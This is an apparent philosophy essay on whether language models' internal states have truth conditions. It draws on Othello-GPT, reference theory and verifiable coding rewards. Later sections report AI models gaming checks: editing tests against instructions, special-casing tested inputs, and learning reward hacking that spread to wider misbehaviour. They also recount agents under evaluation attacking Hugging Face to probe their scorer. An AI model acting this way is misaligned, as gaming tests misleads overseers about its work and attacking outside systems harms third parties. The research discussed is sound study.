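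The method resembles success semantics because it uses an agent's actions and goals to work out how the agent takes the world to be. It also requires us to know the goals already. But Richens and colleagues deny that their theorem shows how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, but it might contain no state that guides different actions the way a belief does.

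The theorem also leaves little room for false beliefs. The recovered model is accurate because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent in the real environment. They also describe a variant in which the agent only has to choose well by the standards of its own model, and the same procedure recovers that model even if it is wrong. A model that can be wrong is closer to belief, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model.

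The original theorem also doesn't cover beliefs about hidden things, like the block in the dark, because the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation and to agents that choose partly at random. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below one half.

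Real agents rarely meet such strict conditions, but the method may still work when they don't. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models the researchers recovered from the agents were still accurate on average.

An experiment could combine this variety of goals with the Sokoban method of changing internal states. A developer could train an agent sometimes to go through the gate and sometimes to make sure it is shut. The developer could then find the state that represents the gate as open and switch it on while the gate is closed. If the state is a belief, the agent should walk into the closed gate when its goal is to go through, and try to shut the gate when its goal is to make sure it is shut.

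## Does text prediction alone already fix truth conditions?

Unlike the Sokoban network and AlphaZero, which learned from reward without human text, a base model learns from human text without reward. If a base model's states already have truth conditions about the world, it doesn't need verifiable rewards to supply them, though rewards might still change them.

### What counts as success for a base model

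To apply success semantics here, we need an action and a standard of success. The obvious action is emitting a token, and the obvious standard is low loss, meaning the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Suppose a state inside a base model leads it to continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". The action succeeds if "Canberra" does come next, so that is also the condition under which the state is true, which makes the state about a piece of text rather than a city.

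This is a little crude, because a base model spreads its probability over many tokens. Suppose 80% of the pages containing this sentence end it with "Canberra", 20% end it with "Sydney", and nothing earlier on a page indicates which. The model's average loss then depends on how it divides its probability between the two words.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss |
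|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Suppose a model is trained to predict the next word on pages that name Australia's capital, and about 80% of them have "Canberra". Its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each word equals the share of pages with that word. A model that was almost certain of the true answer would have a much higher loss. The state that sets these probabilities works best if about 80% of such pages have "Canberra", so its truth condition seems to be a fact about how often people write a word.

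Success semantics also requires us to compare different actions that depend on the same state. The state might help the model predict sentences about parliament, embassies and school quizzes. These successes all depend on writers treating Canberra as the capital, which is closer to geography than a word frequency is but is still a fact about writers. As in Williams's example of Warsaw, the predictions would still succeed if the capital moved and nobody had heard.

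The comparison also lacks a variety of desires. A prompt changes which continuations are probable, but a good prediction always matches the text. Like the Sokoban network, a base model has a single goal, so its successes are compatible with more than one way of dividing content between its beliefs and its desires.

### Tracking the world in order to predict text

Someone who cares only about predicting words may still need to know about the world. A lawyer who wants to predict a witness's answers will do better if he knows where she was on the night of the crime. This is so whether she plans to tell the truth or hide it. His belief is about where she was, even though he only wants to predict what she will say. A base model might likewise keep track of the world in order to predict text.

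Williams examines this possibility in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He imagines a model continuing a text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the actual capitals and adjust its answer away from the truth, or it might rely directly on statistics about which names occur together.

Researchers have found many matches between language models and the world. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in models' activity along which events lie roughly in order of date. Williams calls such a match a structural correspondence, meaning that relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. But correspondences are easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents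 asteroids.

Williams holds that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. The system's later processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things outside. He finds some evidence that later processing does respond to them in an experiment by Merullo and colleagues. They identified a vector, a list of numbers, that a network added to its activity when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the network was processing "China", it could produce "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

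Whether the match contributes to success depends on what success is, and for Williams a system's history determines that. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but it succeeds only when it catches food, because catching food made the habit persist. A base model's habits persisted through pretraining because they produced probable text. So matching the real capitals contributes to the model's success only if it helps the model predict probable words, true or not.

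Williams proposes a test of whether a model relies on the real pairs of countries and capitals or on the names that most often occur together, which may include "Australia" with "Sydney" and "Nigeria" with "Lagos". Experimenters could adjust the model's internal geometry to fit one set of pairs or the other more closely. If the model relies on the real pairs, fitting those should improve its predictions more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they pushed a model's activity away from a city's correct coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they scored the answers against the truth, not against probable text, and didn't test the rival explanation.

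Even the full test would not rule out the possibility that the model tracks what well-informed writers *believe*. These writers believe that Canberra is the capital, so a result favouring "Canberra" over "Sydney" would count against mere word statistics but would not show whether the model tracks the facts or the writers' beliefs. To separate those, experimenters would need a question that most informed writers get wrong, and on such a question a base model gets a lower loss by agreeing with the writers. Similarly, if the witness misremembers where she was, the lawyer will predict her answers better by knowing what she remembers than by knowing where she actually was.

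Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a network can save parameters by tracking situations instead of memorising sentences, because there are far more descriptions than situations. This is a good reason to expect networks to do more than memorise sentences. But a single state that tracks what informed writers believe would be just as compact as one that tracks the fact, so efficiency is no reason to expect one rather than the other.

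Writers' beliefs matter less when the text depends on something other than opinion. A weather station's log depends on the weather, and a record of legal moves in a game depends on the rules and the position. Games are therefore a better place to look for content that isn't about writers.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from 2023. As Coelho Mollo and Millière recount, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change sides. A move that traps nothing is illegal. The transcript lists the moves but doesn't show who owns each disc, so predicting legal moves is much easier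 for a system that keeps track of the board.

Nanda and colleagues found directions in the network's activity that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. They then changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in that activity while keeping the transcript the same, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

For example, suppose three squares lie in a row. The first has my disc, the second has my opponent's, and the third is empty. I can legally play on the third square because that traps my opponent's disc. If an experimenter makes the network represent the middle disc as mine, the network should stop expecting that move, because there is nothing to trap along that row, unless the move traps discs in another direction.

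The Sokoban study lacked this kind of test, which gives a network false information about its surroundings and not just a different plan. The test also suits success semantics. The network predicts legal moves by combining its state for the middle disc with its states for the neighbours, so its predictions vary with the neighbours. All of these predictions fit the rules if the middle disc is the opponent's. We can therefore say that the state is true if the disc is the opponent's, which makes it false after the intervention.

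It's less clear that this truth condition extends beyond the text. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole board from the list of moves. "The disc is the opponent's" and "the moves so far leave the disc with the opponent" are therefore true in exactly the same legal games, and success semantics can't distinguish between descriptions that are true in the same situations. The two would differ if a player secretly turned over a disc, but the training gave the network no way to detect that. Australia's capital is a different kind of fact, because no rule lets a reader work it out from the words on a page. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that text prediction can produce states that guide predictions and can be false, but much weaker evidence that those states represent anything the text leaves open.

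Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious too, pointing out that ordinary text is messy, unlike games, which have fixed pieces and explicit rules. In a later post about their paper, they claim that prediction alone can be enough, but "more tentatively" than they make their claim about later training, and they find it most plausible in formally constrained domains.

### Words that inherit their reference

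Othello-GPT's states had to acquire their content in training, but the words in a language model's output had meanings before anyone built the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that that history may be enough for the model's words to refer to things in the world.

Their main example is a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. It was Gödel who proved this. Luke texts the sentence to a friend. What he writes is false because his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone, because their marks would lack the history of use that leads from Luke's word back to Peano.

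The words in a model's training text have such histories too, so a model's words may refer even though it receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that they do. For them the central question is whether a model belongs to our speech community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person cut off from the world since birth except for a screen of text. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This shows that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person and can form intentions, so the example doesn't show that a model has everything reference requires.

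Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the conclusion for names such as "Peano" and words for natural kinds such as "water", but deny that it extends to most of language. It is hard to say what the history of "democracy" would lead back to. The word "here" picks out the speaker's location, and a language model doesn't have one in the ordinary sense. They also object that models work with tokens, which often aren't words. For example, one system splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This last objection is weak, because Luke's message is still about Peano even though his phone breaks it into characters.

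Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that only people refer to things, not words. They think the friend who reads Luke's text connects it to Peano herself, as she would if she read the ants' trail. Mandelkern and Linzen had set aside the question of whether a model itself refers, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying reference altogether. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, the output "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only as its readers interpret it.

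Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, separates theories of what gives mental states their content from theories of what gives words their meaning. He argues that a model's outputs could be meaningful even if the model had no mental states with content, because a newcomer can use an existing language without having created its meanings. On Gareth Evans's account of names, one of the theories Grindrod applies, a model can use a name but can't be one of the "producers" who sustain the practice of using it.

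The distinction between words and internal states matters for success semantics. A station display might read "The London train leaves at five" when the train leaves at four. The sentence is false, and "London" refers to London, but the display doesn't believe anything. The agent on the three-by-three grid had no words, but it did have a state that represented where the block was. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about a base model's words, the truth conditions of its internal states remain an open question.

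### The argument from testimony

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states do have content. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to uranium because their knowledge comes from others who have dealt with it. Models learn from text written by people who live in the world, so a model's states can likewise carry information about uranium, even though the model has never had contact with any.

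The argument is persuasive on this point, because if indirect contact were not enough for content, much of what people think about ancient cities and distant stars would also lack it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that training selected the state for carrying that information, and readers differ from base models on this requirement. Someone who finds out that a newspaper invented a story stops believing it. A base model with the same evidence may represent the story as false, but it must still predict how people who believe the story retell it.

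For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference training, the stage after pretraining in which people prefer accurate answers. They imagine two models with identical weights. One went through both stages, and the other reached those weights by luck from pretraining alone. On their view, the lucky model has whatever content pretraining can provide, but it lacks the content that preference training gave the other model's states. Whyte's principle ignores history, so it gives both models the same content.

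Grindrod objects that it would be odd for such a minor procedure to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since pretraining produces most of a model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, and that many simple organisms have states with content. This answers Grindrod's objection. But the two models would do exactly the same things, so the extra content in one of them can't explain any difference in what they do.

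### Meaning from inference

Inferentialists start from an expression's role in reasoning, which they identify with its meaning, rather than from reference. On their view, understanding "elm" partly means being ready to conclude that an elm is a tree. Robert Brandom, who raised the problem of unforeseen obstacles for success semantics, is a leading defender of this approach.

Inferentialism gives the most direct account of how text prediction could produce content. Text is full of reasoning, and a model that predicts it well has to learn what people infer from what. Such inferences plausibly make up the whole meaning of "and": from "A and B" we can infer A, and from A together with B we can infer "A and B". A base model could learn that meaning from text as well as anyone could, without a reward or contact with the world.

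Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for logical words but think those words are a small, special group. Mandelkern and Linzen use an example from Hilary Putnam to show why inference isn't enough to fix what other words refer to. On an imaginary planet, a liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people there draw the same inferences with "water" as people here, but their word refers to a different liquid. Papineau's swap raises the same problem within one language. If we exchanged umbrellas and scarves throughout a person's beliefs, every inference would keep its form.

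An inferentialist can also count the steps from seeing rain to "it's raining", and from "it's raining" to fetching an umbrella, as part of a word's role. These steps connect words to the world, but a base model takes neither. It can learn from text only the part of that role that connects words to other words.

### Which question could rewards affect?

Verifiable rewards can do very little to determine what a model's words refer to. People used "Canberra" to refer to the city long before anyone trained a language model, and rewards don't change that history. The exception might be a word that a model coins while reasoning. It would have no history of human use, so its reference would have to come from something else, perhaps the model's own states and training.

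Rewards could affect the truth conditions of internal states, because they change what counts as success. Suppose a verifier accepts only "Canberra" as Australia's capital. Giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 now earns more reward on average than giving it 0.80, although 20% of the pages still have "Sydney". Training favours states that fit the verifier where its answers differ from the writers'.

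Williams argues from human preferences, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, on the grounds that people reward answers for being true. But people can reward only what they believe to be true. Their ratings, like the text a model learns to predict, therefore leave open the rival interpretation that the model represents what people believe rather than what is true. A stored answer can have this problem too, since somebody had to supply it. A test that runs a program avoids it, because whether the program passes depends on what it does and not on what anyone thinks it will do.

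## If the reward only checks a proxy, what are the beliefs about?

A test that runs a program checks only a small part of what the program does. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks, one of which is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. The model drafts the function and revises it until some internal state leads it to stop and submit. The verifier returns 1 if the function passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

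The state might represent the program as correct, meaning that it gives the right count for every pair of dates, or as passing the tests.

| Program | Tests | Reward | "This program is correct" | "This program passes the tests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | 1 | True | True |
| Correct | Fails | 0 | True | False |
| Faulty | Passes | 1 | False | True |
| Faulty | Fails | 0 | False | False |

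The reward only distinguishes programs that pass the tests from programs that fail them. If success means full marks from the verifier, submitting a program succeeds if and only if it passes, so success semantics seems to favour "this program passes the tests" as the content of the system's belief.

But this takes the desire for granted. The model would submit the same program whether it wanted to submit a correct one and believed this one was correct, or wanted to submit a passing one and believed this one would pass. This is the same problem as Papineau's swap of umbrellas and scarves. We could let the history of reward settle what the model wants, but then every mistake by the verifier would help determine the content of the model's desires and beliefs. That seems wrong, because a teacher who occasionally marks a correct sum wrong doesn't change what her pupils mean by "plus".

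### Ten tests

The verifier may make so few mistakes that we can ignore them. Suppose half the programs are correct, correct programs always pass, and each of ten tests independently catches a faulty program with probability 0.3.

chance that a faulty program passes = (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

share of passing programs that are correct = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028) ≈ 0.97

Only about 2.8% of faulty programs pass, and about 97% of passing programs are correct. Out of 1,000 programs, 514 pass and 14 of those are faulty.

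We can't infer what the state represents from this close correlation. A state that perfectly tracked passing would disagree with one that perfectly tracked correctness on only 14 programs in 1,000. Training would reward the first slightly more often, but that small advantage might matter less than which property is easier for the network to compute.

We could pick whichever property the state correlates with more closely. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes principles that say a state represents what it carries information about, as well as principles that appeal to how a system uses the state. But a signal can be about something it doesn't reliably accompany. A beaver's tail splash warns other beavers of danger, and they dive for cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on Ruth Millikan's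 theory, a representation needs to have matched its content only often enough to benefit whatever uses it. The splash could therefore mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms.

The correlation also depends on which programs the model writes, and training changes that. If training led the model to fit 10% of its faulty programs to the tests so that they always passed, about 12.5% of all its faulty programs would pass the same tests, and the share of passing programs that are correct would fall from 97% to 89%.

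### Flies or small dark things?

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem with frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in its habitat is usually a fly. Jerry Fodor asked whether the brain state that triggers the snap represents a fly or a small, dark, moving thing. If the two always coincide where frogs live, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't settle which one the state represents.

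The standard reply is that a trait's function depends on what *caused* its selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the function of hearts is to pump. This reply rules out side effects, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. The frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so being food and being small, dark and moving both helped cause the selection. Similarly, in the coding case, the program earned its reward because it passed, and it usually passed because it was correct, so neither property is a side effect.

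Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that two problems are mixed together here. The first is that any step in the causal chain leading to an animal's state could be the state's content, so we have to choose between, for example, the insect and the light it reflects into the eye. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem for machine learning. The second is that even if we settle on the insect, many of its properties helped to feed the animal, such as being small, nutritious and free of poison. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory can exclude the light but can't choose between these properties. The coding case mostly raises this second, harder problem, because being correct and passing certain tests are both properties of the same program.

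### Applying the answers to code

The philosophers who tried to solve the frog problem weren't thinking of coding models, so applying their answers takes some interpretation. One approach is to look for whatever explains the success that made a trait persist. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could work for language models, with the lowering of the loss in the role of natural selection. In reward training, that role belongs to the verifier's score. Passing then has the stronger claim, because once a program has passed, its correctness makes no further difference to the reward. The state's match with correctness could be only a by-product of its match with passing, the kind of possibility that Williams raises in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

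But the same reasoning also counts against "this passes the tests". Once the verifier has returned a 1, whether the program passed makes no further difference to training. If we always chose the property closest to the reward, every state that leads a model to answer, in any subject, would represent the answer as one that will earn reward. Artiga cites Karen Neander's remark that a theory on which all mental states represent that today is Tuesday would avoid indeterminacy and still be a terrible theory. "This will earn reward" is almost as uninformative. Anyone who prefers "this passes the tests" needs a reason to choose that property over correctness, which is one step further from the reward.

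Millikan looks at what uses the state. In the frog, that is the prey-catching system, which fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state represents food. In the coding model, the process that uses the state determines whether the model submits or revises its program. If training shaped that process only to submit programs that earn full marks, it needs the program to pass.

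But the model may use the same state for other purposes. Suppose it writes the working-day function and then builds a payroll program on it. The state leads the model to treat the function as finished, and the payroll program calls the function with dates that the function's own tests didn't include. The payroll program will work only if the counts for those dates are right. Its tests will also cover only some dates, but other programs that use the function will need correct counts for other dates. The more varied these programs are, the closer the condition for them all to work comes to the function being correct for every date. A person who runs the payroll program also needs correct counts, but on Millikan's theory her needs matter only if they helped to shape the model, for example because the developer retrained it after complaints.

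Neander looks at what the system can detect. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. She therefore thinks the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The coding model's state occurs before the hidden tests run, so their results can't have caused it. Its causes are the task description and the text of the program. The model might be able to work out from these whether a short program is correct, or it might respond only to signs of careful work, such as a check for missing dates. Neander's approach suggests either "this is correct" or "this looks like careful code", but not "this passes". If the model could run the tests before submitting, a message that they had all passed could cause the state, and the content might change even though the verifier was the same. But Neander proposes her theory for perception,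 and judging a program may be too unlike perception for it to apply.

The disagreement between Millikan and Neander would remain even if we knew exactly what the system would do. Pietroski imagines animals called kimu, in which red things cause a certain brain state. They enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Pietroski thinks the state represents red. He points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. She can agree that the kimu would approach the flag, but say that they would be making a fatal mistake.

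We could also decline to choose between the candidates. Papineau holds that the content of such states is indeterminate in creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires, and Bergman (2024) argues that functional theories can tolerate some indeterminacy. That may be the right view of a model that only ever submits or revises. We could instead combine them, as Nicholas Agar does when he suggests that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. But a state with the content "this program is correct *and* passes" would be false whenever a bad test rejected a correct program.

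### When correctness and passing come apart

Real tests are often worse than the ten in the example. In 2026, OpenAI published audits of two widely used collections of coding tasks. Developers use these collections to measure models, not necessarily to train them, but the collections check programs with hidden tests, as a verifier does.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so they weren't a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, which is at least 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need. One test required a function name that wasn't in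 the problem description, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

A model can pass such tests by guessing or remembering what the original programmer did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and added that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. If that reasoning is a fair guide to its internal states, the model had a belief about the tests.

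OpenAI recommended another collection, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. This audit also found tests that let faulty programs through. The engineers judged that the tests covered too little in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The top model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% were sound, so the model must have passed some of the broken ones.

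*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post reporting an independent audit of the whole collection, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. It also argues that the tests partly measure how well a model can guess what the software's maintainers had in mind. For example, a test that requires one programmer's choice of name depends on that programmer's preferences as well as on what the code does. So a check that runs a program can still depend on the opinions of whoever wrote the test.

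### Tests that contradict the task

In these audits, the mismatches between correctness and passing were accidental. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created them deliberately in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require 3 from a function that should return 2 for some input. No correct program could pass. They told the models to put the description first, so any pass meant that a model had followed the tests instead. The altered tests play roughly the same role for coding models as the red flag does for the kimu.

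When only one expected value had changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, and 2.9% of smaller, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that handled the tested case differently from other cases.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On small problems whose tests contradicted both each other and the description, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with one prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The loosest prompt asked for a program that passed all the tests, so in some of these passes GPT-5 was doing what it was told. But it still passed more than 85% of the time with a prompt that asked only for a program that followed the description.

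The strictest prompt could work only if GPT-5 could recognise that a test conflicted with the description. It therefore probably has one state for whether a program fits the description and another for whether it passes the tests, and the prompt affects which of them controls what it submits. If so, we should ask of each state separately whether it is about being correct or about passing. The experiment doesn't answer this for any particular state, because a model may believe that its program is wrong and submit it anyway. The experiment also doesn't show that verifiable rewards produced these states, since a base model could already have learned from text that programs can be wrong and still pass their tests.

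Researchers could also change the states themselves. They could find a state that precedes submission on ordinary tasks and check whether it follows the description or the tests on altered tasks. Then they could switch it on artificially under two instructions, one to write a correct program and the other to write a faulty program that passes the tests, in order to expose weak tests. If the state represents the program as correct, switching it on should make the model submit under the first instruction and keep looking under the second. If it represents the program as passing, switching it on shouldn't make the model keep looking under the second instruction.

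Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to code. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The verifier rewarded the same cheating in both versions, yet what the model learned from it generalised differently. The study measured behaviour, not the content of internal states, but it gives a reason not to infer that content from the rewards alone.

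### Beliefs about the scorer

A model can also have beliefs about the verifier itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents had written and found that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks.

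The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. They got this idea from a paper about the test, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included that check. So they had a false belief about what the scorer would pass, which is hard to explain if a model's states can represent only what correlates with reward.

To analyse a huge number of messages, METR relied heavily on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable, and it didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. An agent's stated reason may also differ from the state that made it act. But the incident still supports *ImpossibleBench*'s conclusion that a model can represent a task and the check on it separately.

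### Do better verifiers help?

Adding more tests helps less when they miss the same faults, as tests by the same person tend to. With thirty independent tests instead of ten, only about one faulty program in 44,000 would pass. But if 1% of faulty programs have a fault that none of the developer's tests could reveal, about 1% will still pass, however many tests the developer adds.

A developer can test some programs on every possible input. A function that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 has only 65,536 possible inputs. If the tests cover all of them and the expected answers are right, passing the tests and being correct are the same condition on the program's behaviour, so success semantics can't separate them, just as it can't separate water from H₂O. Most useful programs accept far too many inputs to test them all. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it shows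 only that the program satisfies a formal statement of what it should do, which somebody has to write.

Using different kinds of verifier is more promising, because they are less likely to share blind spots. Suppose the developer has ten and picks one at random for each program, without telling the model which. A program is then certain to be rewarded only if it would pass all ten. Each new verifier would bring this condition closer to correctness if verifiers erred only by accepting faulty programs, but OpenAI's audits show that tests also reject correct ones. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct programs, independently of the others, only about 60% of correct programs would pass all ten.

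An explanation-based theory does better here. A program's correctness explains why it does well with verifiers that have little else in common, whereas its passing a particular verifier explains the reward only when the developer uses that verifier. But a rival content, "this passes whichever verifier is running", still fits every reward.

Fred Dretske faced this problem with animals. He suggested that an animal's state represents a thing, rather than the signs of it, only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. If a frog could learn to find flies by sound, smell and any number of other signs, its state wouldn't be merely about small dark shapes. Barry Loewer replied that every animal stops learning when it dies, so its state could always be about a finite list of signs instead. This reply applies even more clearly to a model, because training ends on a definite date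 and the developer can list the verifiers.

Loewer mentioned that Dretske might appeal to signs that an animal *could* have learned, though he wasn't sure this would work. Nobody can rerun an animal's life to see what else it could have learned, but a developer can copy a model and continue training it with a new verifier. If the state the model learned with the old verifier represents programs as correct, it should help the model do well with the new one almost at once, but if that state represents quirks of the old tests, the model will have to learn something new.

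A quick success would still be compatible with a third possible content of the belief, that a competent programmer would accept the program. To test for that, the new verifier should check something competent programmers sometimes get wrong. Many people forget that 1900 was not a leap year, so the developer could check the working-day function on dates from early 1900, taking the expected counts from a calendar of that year.

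## Can checked answers give mathematical beliefs their truth conditions?

Success semantics has trouble with truths that hold in every possible situation, such as the fact that 91 is the product of 7 and 13 and therefore not prime. Mathematical truths are of this kind, and mathematics is one of the subjects on which developers most often train language models with verifiable rewards.

### Truths that hold in every situation

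González de Prado Salas assumes, as he says defenders of success semantics do, that a belief's content determines the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. The set for "my umbrella is in the car" excludes every world in which the umbrella is somewhere else. The sets for "91 is the product of 7 and 13" and "there is no largest prime" exclude no worlds. If content is just the set, these two beliefs have the same content, and so does every other true mathematical belief. All false mathematical beliefs also share a content, since they are true in no world. R. B. Braithwaite, a follower of Ramsey, kept mathematical beliefs out of his account. Rumfitt reports that Braithwaite took believing something to be a disposition to act as if it were so, but applied this only to what could have been false.

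Whyte's principle has the same result. Suppose a caretaker has 91 chairs and wants to put them in equal rows with none left over. He believes that 91 is the product of 7 and 13, so he sets out seven rows of thirteen. He succeeds if there are 91 chairs and they fit in the hall, but those conditions belong to his other beliefs. If we assume that his other beliefs are true and leave obstacles aside, he succeeds in every remaining situation. So does someone who uses the same belief to pack 91 jars into seven boxes. Comparing the two actions removes everything about chairs and jars and leaves a condition that always holds. If the caretaker had believed that 91 is the product of 6 and 15, he would have had a chair left over every time, so that belief gets a condition that never holds. The principle separates the true belief from the false one, but it doesn't specify what either is about.

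"There is no largest prime" is harder to act on. A programmer who believes it might write a program that tests each number above a given starting point until it finds a prime. She sets no upper limit because she expects the search to end. Given enough time and memory, it always does, so success semantics also gives her belief a truth condition that always holds. But each search needs only *some* prime above its starting point. If there were a largest prime and it had a trillion digits, every search anyone has run would still have succeeded. To connect her success with a belief about all primes, we would have to count searches that no computer could finish.

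### Telling the beliefs apart by what they lead to

The caretaker's belief leads him to set out rows, and the programmer's leads her to leave out a limit. A defender of success semantics could say that the beliefs differ in content because they support different actions. Shojaeenejad dealt with water and H₂O in a similar way, by adding a second theory based on inference. There, success still determined much of the content, because it excluded a glass of gin. In mathematics, success contributes only the verdict "true" or "false", and the second theory has to supply everything else.

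It is impossible for 91 not to be the product of 7 and 13. If we ask what would happen if it weren't, presumably the rows wouldn't come out even, but we would have to make up the rest of the arithmetic, and nothing the caretaker does determines how.

A better version of the reply starts with the parts of the belief, as Papineau did for beliefs that nobody can act on. The concept of seven also occurs in ordinary beliefs that could have been false. Someone who believes that seven guests are coming lays seven plates, and each guest gets one with none left over if and only if seven guests come. Beliefs like this could fix what "seven" and "thirteen" contribute to truth conditions, and beliefs about rows and boxes could do the same for "product". The caretaker's belief would then have different parts from other true mathematical beliefs, even though they are all true in the same situations. A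 language model might qualify too, if it uses the same state for "seven" in multiplication as when a list has seven entries and its program must handle each one.

This helps less with the belief that there is no largest prime. We can explain "prime" with chairs, since a prime number of chairs can't be set out in several equal rows of more than one chair each. But no collection of chairs corresponds to "there is no largest", so successes with particular collections still don't account for the generalisation in the belief.

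### Beliefs about sentences

Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), still treated the contents of beliefs as sets of possible worlds but changed what mathematical beliefs are about. Roughly, someone who learns that 91 is the product of 7 and 13 learns that the sentence "91 is the product of 7 and 13" expresses a truth. If people had used "7" for the number eight, the sentence would have been false. So the belief excludes some situations, and we can use Whyte's principle to identify which ones. A pupil who wants to write a true sentence, and writes this one, succeeds in exactly the situations in which it expresses a truth.

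The view suits language models, since they act by producing sentences. It also brings back the problem of proxies, because "this sentence expresses a truth" and "the verifier will accept this sentence" can differ in truth value when the answer key is wrong.

It faces objections as an account of anyone's beliefs. An English speaker and a French speaker seem to believe the same thing about 91, although they would use different sentences to express it. A person can also know what all the symbols mean without knowing whether 8,633 is prime. (It isn't, because it is 89 × 97.) But "8,633 is prime" is false in every situation in which the symbols have their usual meanings. So if she believes they have those meanings, her beliefs already exclude every situation in which the sentence is true, and she should have nothing left to find out.

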